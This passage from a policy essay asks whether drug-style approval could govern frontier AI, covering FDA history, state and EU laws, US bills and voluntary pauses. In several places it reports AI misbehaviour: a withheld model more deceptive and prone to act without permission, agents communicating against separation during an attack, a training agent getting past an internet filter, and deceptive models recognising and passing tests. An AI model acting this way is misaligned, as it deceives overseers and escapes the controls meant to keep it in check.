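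Developers can also narrow the gap between the proxy and the real system. They save copies of a model throughout training, and could stop at intervals to test the latest one. Before each new stage, they would write down how often they expect the model to deceive users or exceed its instructions at the next stop. If a forecast proved badly wrong, they would pause until they could explain why. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a useful trial of this method. OpenAI withheld it in September 2026 because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. A record of forecasts and results from many training runs would show how far ahead tests on earlier copies can be trusted, and for which kinds of behaviour.

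## What does drug approval do, and could it work for frontier AI?

OpenAI chose to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. A drug company with worrying trial results has less choice, because it can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research helped found modern AI, wants a similar rule for new AI models. According to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, he said on a podcast that convincing the FDA takes "about $1 billion worth of work" and called this "the very least we should have for AI".

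*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) stresses that approval regulation combines the power to require tests with the power to refuse a product based on the results. Many rules include only one of these powers. For example, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made developers of the largest AI models report certain test results but did not let officials block a model because of them.

### One drug from the laboratory to the clinic

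Bristol-Myers Squibb and AstraZeneca developed dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug that makes the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine. They tested it for toxic effects in animals before giving it to people, and longer studies in mice and rats found no increase in tumours. The FDA's power begins before the first human trial, when a company must submit its plans and the agency can halt them.

In phase one, healthy volunteers took single doses of up to 500 milligrams, 50 times the highest dose later sold. In phase two, 389 people with type 2 diabetes took one of five doses, a placebo or an older drug for 12 weeks, which helped the investigators choose a dose. Phase three trials were larger and longer. In one, 546 patients added dapagliflozin or a placebo to their usual treatment for 24 weeks. The investigators measured HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months and serves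 as a surrogate for later damage from diabetes. HbA1c fell by 0.84 percentage points on the highest dose and 0.30 on the placebo.

The companies sent the FDA their dossier at the end of 2010. The drug clearly lowered blood sugar, but the trials found nine bladder cancers among about 5,500 patients who took it, and one among about 3,200 who did not. These numbers were too small to show that the drug was responsible. In January 2012 the FDA declined to approve the drug and asked for more data. European regulators approved it that November. The FDA approved it in January 2014, after the companies submitted further trial results, and required more studies to be done once the drug was on sale.

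The largest of these studies followed 17,160 patients for about four years. It found 26 bladder cancers in the dapagliflozin group and 45 in the placebo group, so the earlier difference was probably due to chance. Fewer patients on the drug went into hospital with heart failure. A separate trial then tested dapagliflozin as a treatment for heart failure, and the FDA approved that use in 2020.

### Why companies run tests they would rather skip

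Suppose that a company thinks an untested drug has a 50% chance of being safe. A safe drug would earn it $1 billion, and a dangerous one would cost it $250 million in lawsuits and lost trade. Trials that would settle the matter cost $200 million. If the company sells the drug untested, it can expect to make

0.5 × $1,000m − 0.5 × $250m = $375m

If it runs the trials and sells the drug only if it is safe, it can expect

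0.5 × $1,000m − $200m = $300m

The company therefore does better by skipping the trials, even though a dangerous drug might do patients far more than $250 million worth of harm. If a regulator refuses all untested drugs, the company earns nothing by skipping the trials, so they become worth their cost. A duty to test would not be enough on its own, because the company could run a small, cheap trial that was unlikely to find anything. If the regulator could refuse drugs but companies had no duty to test them, it would have little evidence on which to base its decision.

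Before 1938, American companies could legally sell a new drug without testing whether it was safe. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier AI models, describes how one company in 1937 checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained an ingredient of antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and in 1962 it also required evidence of effectiveness.

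Carpenter and Ezell describe another incentive. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next one. This incentive could be stronger in AI, because developers replace their models so often that they would need the regulator's approval again almost immediately.

The evidence also benefits people other than the regulator. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI Now, a research group critical of the large technology companies, considers producing this knowledge as important as keeping bad products off the market.

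### What approval leaves to others

Approval determines what a company may sell, but it doesn't make doctors use the best treatment, or even a good one. By mid-2021, dapagliflozin had been on sale in the United States for seven years and approved for heart failure for one. In a study of nearly 500 US hospitals, Pierce and colleagues found that only about a fifth of eligible heart failure patients discharged over the next twelve months went home with a prescription for a drug of this type. Whether a patient receives an approved drug depends on the doctor's habits, clinical guidelines, insurance coverage, and sometimes the doctor's fear of being sued.

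Doctors can also use treatments that nobody has approved for the purpose. American doctors may prescribe a drug approved for one condition to treat others, which is known as off-label prescribing. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated that 21% of prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that nearly three quarters of these had little or no scientific support. Surgeons don't need FDA approval for a new operation, although the agency regulates the devices they use. In 2002 Moseley and colleagues found that a common operation for arthritic knees relieved pain no better than a sham operation in which the surgeon only made cuts in the skin.

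The first of Woolf's two kinds of translation turns a discovery into a tested treatment, and the second gets that treatment to patients. Drug approval makes companies finish the first but does little for the second, where most of the delays Woolf complained about occur. An FDA for AI is therefore the wrong model for anyone who hopes to close the whole translational gap, because medicine has closed only part of its own.

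However, approval might do more to spread safety methods in AI than it does to spread drugs in medicine. A drug company applies to the regulator, but doctors decide whether to use the drug. A frontier developer would both apply for approval of a model and choose its safety methods, so a refusal would put pressure directly on the company that decides whether to adopt them. Aircraft makers are in the same position, since they choose the safety features and need a certificate for the whole aircraft.

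### Do the conditions hold in AI?

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make drug approval workable, and ask how far frontier AI meets them.

The regulator needs **an identifiable product**. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took it. But a developer or customer can alter an AI model's risks by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. If one version causes harm, officials may not know which other versions share the fault. They also need a rule for deciding which models to examine. *Certified Safe* proposes a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training, such as 10²⁶ operations. But it reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, released in late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models as training became more efficient.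 In July 2026 the US government had still not settled what counts as a frontier model for its voluntary reviews, according to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

Approval at the point of sale may also come too late. A failed drug on a laboratory shelf endangers hardly anybody, but a thief can copy an unreleased model, and its developer can use it internally. A rule about sales would not have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes requiring developers to get permission before training a model as well as before releasing it.

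AI does better on **identifiable firms**, because only a few companies train the leading models and everyone knows who they are. In drug law, the sponsor that prepares the dossier is responsible to the FDA, whether or not it discovered the molecule. An AI law could similarly make whoever brings a model to market responsible for it. That would be harder with open-weight models, because thousands of people can publish modified copies and few of them could afford serious tests.

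The comparison is weakest for **tests that measure known risks**. Many drugs can damage the liver, and researchers know which warning signs to look for. If a drug raises certain blood measurements together and nothing else explains the rise, about one in ten of the affected patients can be expected to suffer severe liver injury. A trial with a few thousand patients can therefore reveal a risk of severe injury even if no one in the trial suffers it. Nothing comparable links an AI model's test scores to the probability of a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two difficulties. Experts may be able to name a danger without being able to estimate its probability, and there may be dangers that no one has imagined. Before 2008, American supervisors tested the big mortgage companies against a hypothetical financial crisis, but did not anticipate how far house prices would fall.

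**Observable testing** means that the regulator knows when a company tests its product. A drug company can hardly hide a human trial, since it needs the FDA's permission, hospitals and hundreds of patients. An AI developer can run a test overnight on its own computers, repeat it until the result looks better, and tell nobody. To observe such tests, regulators would need staff with access to the developer's systems. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI has far fewer companies than banking, so it would need far fewer examiners, but regulators would have to compete with developers to hire them.

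Even in medicine, oversight is incomplete. Moore and Furberg, whom Carpenter and Ezell cite, examined the follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments (31%) and submitted another eight for review. Some of the remaining 51 may have needed more than five years. But once a drug is on sale, its maker has less to gain from a study that can only confirm the label's claims or reveal problems. AI Now concludes that the FDA's power is greatest just before a product enters the market and drops sharply afterwards. An AI regulator that approved models quickly in return for promises of later research should expect to wait for much of that research.

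AI meets the condition of **observable development** better than one might expect. Frontier models need large data centres, and the companies that sell computing could report very large training runs. A project of this size would be hard to hide, at least in a country whose government was looking for it. This advantage disappears when somebody retrains an existing model, which takes far less computing, or when the data centre is abroad. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs. They don't assume countries would compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation, for example, was once laxer than American regulation but later became stricter.

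The last condition is **a supportive industry structure**. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best when there are only a few companies to supervise, and frontier AI has even fewer than the drug industry. But drug regulators also get help from doctors and insurers, who can decline to prescribe or pay for an approved drug, and from courts, where injured patients can sue. AI Now calls doctors and insurers a second line of defence for when the FDA has not been rigorous enough. AI has no profession with similar duties towards the people affected by a model.

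Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the lack of good measures of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles, but they write that nothing in their argument is an "impossibility result". The conditions that FDA approval depends on took most of a century to develop. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, officials could remove a bad medicine from sale but could not stop it from reaching the market. Regulation also led drug companies to set up departments to deal with it. Some of what AI now lacks might likewise develop after a law is passed.

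### Two ways to adapt approval

*Certified Safe* takes more from aviation than from medicine. A developer planning a very large training run would first submit the model's design, its security measures and an estimate of how the model's abilities will develop. If the regulator authorised the run, the two would agree during training on requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. The developer would carry out the experiments on the finished model, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for the model's use. The proposal fits the way developers already work, and the regulator would be familiar with the model before the company wanted to launch it.

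In support, *Certified Safe* reports that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. This figure excludes the 346 people who died in 2018 and 2019 when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft flown by Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines crashed. The US aviation regulator had certified the 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand a late change to the software that later pushed the planes' noses down. AI developers also change their products late and know much more about them than any official does, so the 737 MAX may be the more instructive case.

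AI Now would apply drug-style rules closer to the user. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, and it doubts that officials could approve a general-purpose model, since nobody can list everything people will do with it. A program that reads X-rays has a definite purpose, so a regulator can ask how often it is right and whether patients benefit. AI Now thinks the question of benefit is neglected. Most AI policy concerns possible harms, but officials can't judge whether a risk is worth taking if developers never have to show what the product achieves.

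The two proposals protect against different things. Approving individual products could deal with a faulty medical program, but would do little about a general model that helps someone build a weapon or acts against instructions while still inside the company. Those dangers come from the base model itself, and AI Now finds approval least workable at that level. AI Now would require documentation of the base model, including its training data, and suggests drawing on financial regulation to handle risks that spread through a whole system.

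### Delay, incumbents and unclear standards

The most common objection to drug-style approval is that it takes too long. In Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, the analyst Alan Al-Qareh argues that a drug needs about ten years to get from the laboratory to the patient, while a model is out of date in six months. Companies forced to wait would release obsolete models and lose to rivals in countries without such rules.

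Most of those ten years are spent finding and testing the drug. The FDA's own review takes 6 to 10 months, according to *Certified Safe*. That would still be too slow for AI, because the model's successor could be ready by the time the review ended. But developers can run many AI tests within days, and a regulator that followed a model's training could decide soon after training finished. The delay would depend mainly on the slowest test the regulator required. A laboratory trial with human beginners, for example, would take months.

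Delay can do harm even when the regulator has good reasons for it. Americans with diabetes waited two years for dapagliflozin because of a suspected cancer risk that probably did not exist. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, though other economists doubted that the law was the only cause. Nobody can know in advance which delays will prove unnecessary. Delays are easier to justify for a model that might help cause an epidemic than for one that might give bad tax advice, so a sensible regime would examine only a few models, for a few severe dangers.

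Al-Qareh also warns that only the largest companies could afford approval if it cost anything like $1 billion. AI Now, which favours stricter regulation, accepts that the FDA's requirements have reduced competition between drug companies. How serious this problem would be for AI depends on what needs approval. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can probably pay for tests. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models often can't, and if regulators approved individual applications, many applicants would be start-ups like these. Approval is easier to carry out for applications than for models, but its burden would fall on smaller companies.

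Al-Qareh would instead make developers liable for harm and require them to buy insurance from independent insurers, who would assess the models. This would suit losses that money can repair. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, argues in effect that insurance and compensation funds assume somebody can pay for the damage afterwards, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe. A company facing a claim larger than its total value has no further reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it has.

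The objection about unclear standards grew stronger in June 2026. After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not apply the rule selectively, so it shut the models down for everyone. Users lost access on 12 June and regained it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, complains that the government relied on verbal evidence of a jailbreak, published no expert evaluation, and never explained what would make the models safe enough.

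Cato opposes an FDA for AI and expects it would punish companies the government dislikes. But it considers the June episode worse in some ways than formal licensing, because the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds and follow a known procedure. The episode is a poor argument against approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because the government used a power to refuse without the tests that such regulation requires. A company in that position learns that it should negotiate with the White House, but not what evidence to produce. Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill that would shift the burden of proof to the government by requiring officials to persuade a federal judge that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

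### Can approval spread a method that nobody can test?

Regulators can get a safety method into use quickly when they can measure what it does. In 1974 the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to install a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Engineers could check whether the device would have sounded in time on the flight paths of earlier crashes. A regulator could similarly set the share of dangerous requests that a filter against biological weapons must catch and the share of harmless requests it may block. Developers would have a reason to adopt any filter that met the standard, including one from a university.

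For deception, the difficulty is that a pass may mean very little. The effect of a passed test on the regulator's confidence is

odds after the test = odds before × (chance that an honest model passes) / (chance that a deceptive model passes)

Suppose officials think a model is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, and an honest model passes their test 95% of the time. If a deceptive model passes only 5% of the time, a pass raises their confidence that the model is honest from 50% to 95%. If a deceptive model often recognises the test and passes 80% of the time, a pass raises their confidence only to 54%. They would then need the model to pass 13 such tests to reach 90%, and that assumes the results are independent, though a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. Nobody knows how often deceptive models would actually pass, because researchers can measure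 this only on models with planted deception.

A regulator without a good test could refuse every model, which would amount to a ban, or accept weak evidence, which would give a dangerous model an official certificate. It could also require a particular safety method. If it had required inoculation prompting in early 2026, developers would have had to keep using ordinary English prompts even after Africa and Holmes found that users could exploit them.

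Supporters of approval can argue that the power to refuse would lead companies to invent the missing tests, as Kapczynski's account of the drug industry suggests. The history supports them only in part. British researchers published a randomised trial of a tuberculosis drug in 1948, fourteen years before Congress required American companies to prove that their drugs worked. Carpenter and Ezell also stress how much the FDA's methods owed to outside progress in statistics and cancer research. Together, the method and the law had a large effect. The FDA applied the new standard to drugs it had earlier approved on safety alone, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The law made companies pay for a kind of test that scientists had already developed and come to trust.

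*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, notes that regulators can't set requirements while AI has no common scale of danger. It calls for government laboratories and agencies to publish such a scale within six months, with safeguards for each level, modelled on the biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Laboratories can assign a germ to a level because doctors have seen what it does to people. For a new AI model, officials would have to estimate the danger from tests, so the scale would be most reliable for abilities such as hacking and least reliable for hidden aims.

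Approval could therefore speed up the adoption of filters, protection against theft, and barriers that keep an agent off the internet, since outsiders can attack all of these and count how often they fail. It can't yet speed up the adoption of methods meant to make a model honest. Refusing to approve a model would still give researchers time, but officials would have no sound basis for choosing between these methods. Approval might even draw effort away from them, because a developer who needs a certificate will work on whatever the regulator can score.

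## What makes AI developers act on safety evidence without drug-style approval?

A doctor who learns that a treatment harms patients has several reasons, apart from the FDA, to stop using it. Patients can sue, a medical board can take away the doctor's licence, and colleagues share an old and fairly detailed idea of what a good doctor does. Mittelstadt (2019) concluded in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that AI developers mostly lack comparable reasons.

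When Mittelstadt was writing, at least 84 public and private groups had published ethical principles for AI, and many closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles guide behaviour in medicine because the profession has four things that AI development lacks: shared aims, professional norms, proven ways of putting principles into practice, and accountability.

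### How much of Mittelstadt's argument still holds?

Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and doctors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. In an AI company, managers owe that duty to shareholders, not to users or the public. This is still largely true, although Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance, and they normally need at least 2% of the shares. However, the interests of frontier developers and the public overlap more than in Mittelstadt's examples, which include software for insurers, because a developer that loses control of its own model is likely to be among those harmed.

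Medicine's norms developed over centuries, often after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi doctors' experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which US officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers had no comparable history in 2019, but they have some now. Leading companies routinely publish safety frameworks and system cards, and the attack on Hugging Face has had some of the same effect as a medical scandal. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

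However, written norms may have little effect on behaviour. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis finding that a code of conduct has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it. In another study, the code of a large computing association hardly affected the decisions of software engineers and students.

His point about putting principles into practice is now weaker for the most severe dangers. He was thinking of principles such as fairness, which people can accept while disagreeing about what it requires. "Do not help anyone build a biological weapon" is much clearer, and a developer can measure how often a filter enforces it. Honesty is still hard to put into practice, because nobody has a sound test for whether a model is hiding its aims.

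Accountability has changed most since 2019, through new laws in the United States and Europe, but nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model, and no professional body can end an engineer's career. Mittelstadt wanted governments to license developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. He also wanted reformers to focus more on companies than on individuals. This second proposal suits frontier AI better, because the chief executive decides whether to release a model and licensing engineers would make little difference.

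His comparison makes medicine look slightly better than it is. American doctors had all four supports when Woolf reported that patients received only about half of the recommended services. The supports may be necessary for getting evidence into use, but they are not sufficient.

### California holds developers to their own rules

A law can require a test, let someone block a release because of the result, or require a particular safety method. Drug approval law does the first two, but no American state law on frontier AI does both.

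California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. By the day they release a new model, the companies must also publish summaries of their risk assessments under the framework, the results, and how much outsiders took part.

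California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists ten subjects that a company's framework must address but doesn't specify any tests, so the duty to test comes from the company's own promises. A company that promises a laboratory trial breaks the law if it skips the trial, but it can avoid that risk by promising only to "consider" one. This gives companies a legal reason to write the vague phrases that SaferAI marked down in its ratings.

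No official in California can deny a company permission to release a model. A company may publish an alarming safety result and launch the model the same day, unless its own safety framework forbids this. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest to which the main duties apply, takes in that much in about 18 hours. For a company that cares only about money, a fine *F* deters a violation worth *G* if

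*dF* > *G*

where *d* is the probability that the state discovers the violation and wins its case. The drug company in the earlier example could expect to make $75 million more by skipping its trials. With a one-in-two chance of a fine, the fine would have to exceed $150 million to change its decision. Bad publicity may cost a developer more than the fine does, but Mittelstadt points out that reputation protects the public only while the public is paying attention.

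California's legislators had considered a stronger bill. Late amendments, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

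Because of that last change, it is doubtful whether developers have to report an event like the July attack on Hugging Face. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but most parts of the definition require death, bodily injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and the attack is not known to have caused any of these. Otherwise it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents did communicate with each other when OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but it is debatable whether that was deception.

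In other respects the law goes further than drug approval. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. Employees who assess these risks can report a serious danger to the Attorney General, for example if they think managers are ignoring a test result, and the company must not retaliate.

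Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, defend this design as a response to uncertainty. Acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so California lets companies design their own precautions while it collects evidence for later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments are reasonable for a first law, but the statute relies much more on trust than on verification, since officials receive summaries and have no right to test a model. Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the summaries, so they are well informed but not disinterested.

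### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act requires incident reports sooner than California's does, within 72 hours, and assigns oversight to an office inside the state's financial regulator, which has experience supervising powerful companies.

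Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, an idea California dropped. Developers will need an audit of their compliance every year from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly. This would be valuable because outsiders currently depend on the company's word. But a company can get a perfect result by complying with a weak framework, and the auditor cannot stop a release.

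### Europe can withdraw a model

The EU AI Act is closer to drug approval. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

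Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code. If it finds serious grounds for concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of turnover is about eleven days' revenue, while the fine for a single violation in California is a fraction of a day's.

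Unlike a drug company, an AI developer can release its product in Europe without permission. The Commission can have the model withdrawn afterwards, but it has to build a case first. Developers replace models every few months, so the developer may have moved on to a successor before the case is complete. If the model is open-weight, a recall would not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

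The EU AI Act does not require a particular safety method. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories send the European Commission a report on each new model's risks. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, and its willingness to use them against a company that says its tests were adequate will matter more than the wording of the rules.

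### Washington's voluntary reviews and the June shutdown

On paper, the US government has chosen a much lighter approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not create a licensing system.

Ten days later, export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline for 19 days, without a published standard for the models to meet. By contrast, when the FDA declined to approve dapagliflozin, the companies knew what further data could change its decision. A refusal can keep a dangerous model away from the public, but it does little to make developers run better tests if they don't know what evidence could reverse it.

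The episode also changes what "voluntary" review means. A developer may decline to offer its next model, but it now knows that officials who dislike the decision can turn the product off. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring a licence for every advanced model would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called the approach self-regulation after six companies signed the White House accord in September. Both descriptions are partly true. No statute requires companies to ask permission, but they have good reason to find out what the White House thinks before a launch.

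Under the accord, the companies committed to hiring an external auditor by the end of December and to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement reported by Channel NewsAsia. By that second date, they also "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance. Several companies scored zero for internal audit in SaferAI's ratings, so these commitments could be a real improvement if the companies carry them out. However, each company hires its own auditor, and the accord provides no penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings.

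| Rule | Must the developer test? | Can anyone refuse a release? | Does it require a particular safety method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Only as its own framework promises | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Much as in California, with a yearly independent audit of compliance | No | No |
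| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No |
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | No, review is voluntary | No | No |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | No | Yes, in practice, without a published standard | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Monitoring and an external auditor, by voluntary promise | No | No |

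As the last column shows, none of these seven rules would make a developer adopt inoculation prompting, a probe or any other specific method from the research literature. This is probably wise, because researchers quickly found weaknesses in the English version of inoculation prompting. But it means the rules can speed up adoption only indirectly, by making companies look for methods that improve their results.

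### Bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would change this table. Any still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The original version would have stopped states from adding requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan has since revised it to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte has not joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards, although it would give the government power to block dangerous models.

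Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Only the power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once, and most of the draft's measures would begin 18 months after enactment. With a new model family every six months, the first models the evaluators tested would be about three generations ahead of those its sponsors had in mind.

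*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Anthropic's own draft would also let the government block models, but only after convincing a judge.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran in July, is still in committee. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill followed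 the attack on Hugging Face but might not have applied to it, because the attack began in a structured test and most of the agents were copies of an unreleased model.

The new Congress will be friendlier to such proposals. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). If he vetoed a bill that every Democrat supported, its backers would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Developers planning their next few models can't yet treat a federal approval system as likely.

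### When developers stop by themselves

Developers sometimes hold back without being ordered to. Anthropic made the most explicit promise to do so, in a policy that committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that pledge in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones could set the pace.

This is a serious argument about a race between companies. It is weaker for dangers that arise within the developer's own operations, such as a model that attacks other organisations during training, because a pause removes that danger whatever rivals do. The timing is also uncomfortable, because a promise to pause is easy to keep while models are harmless, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as it was becoming hard to keep. California's law would not have prevented the withdrawal even if the pledge had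 been part of a framework under that law, since the company could have published the change and its reasons.

OpenAI had made no comparable promise, yet it halted work several times in 2026. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. *Path to Astra* reports that it also kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In September, after an agent in training got past a filter that restricted its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results.

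The August pause was a small sacrifice. OpenAI had recently released a new main model about every nine weeks, so a two-week delay is noticeable but would not lose it the market. Shelving a finished model is much stronger evidence that developers act on safety results voluntarily, because the company gave up a product it had spent heavily to make. It did so after an unfavourable safety result, without a regulator requiring it.

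OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so the behavior found in the tests was a commercial fault as well as a danger. The company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and another incident so soon after the one at Hugging Face could have brought stricter laws. Customer demand would not have given OpenAI a reason to act if the tests had instead found a danger that customers never notice, such as a small increase in help for people making weapons.

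Outsiders can also see when a developer holds a model back more easily than when it doesn't. They learned about the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from a newspaper, but nobody outside the companies can count the models that went on sale after similar results. The case shows that a developer can act on safety evidence without an approval regime, but not how often developers do.

American nuclear companies have a longer record of policing themselves. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit and rate every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the companies accepted this because one more accident anywhere could have ruined them all. But the institute warned Philadelphia Electric for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect.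 In 1987 the government's regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left. The institute had the evidence first, but managers acted on it only after the regulator had used its power to shut the plant.

### Lawsuits

Courts can hold a company liable for ignoring a safety method that no regulator requires. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather warnings. Radios were not yet standard equipment, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a US appeals court held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

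Hand later put the test for negligence into a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

*B* < *PL*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $10 million a year, so a developer that leaves the filter out is negligent.

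Safety research can change this calculation by showing that *P* is larger than people thought, or by making *B* smaller. If a cheap probe can replace an expensive second model, developers have less excuse for having no monitoring at all. AI developers may be more exposed to liability than doctors. American courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors do, so a doctor can often defend an outdated treatment by showing that it is common. Mittelstadt regretted that AI developers lack a recognised professional standard, and without one they may find it harder to defend an omission by showing that their rivals do the same.

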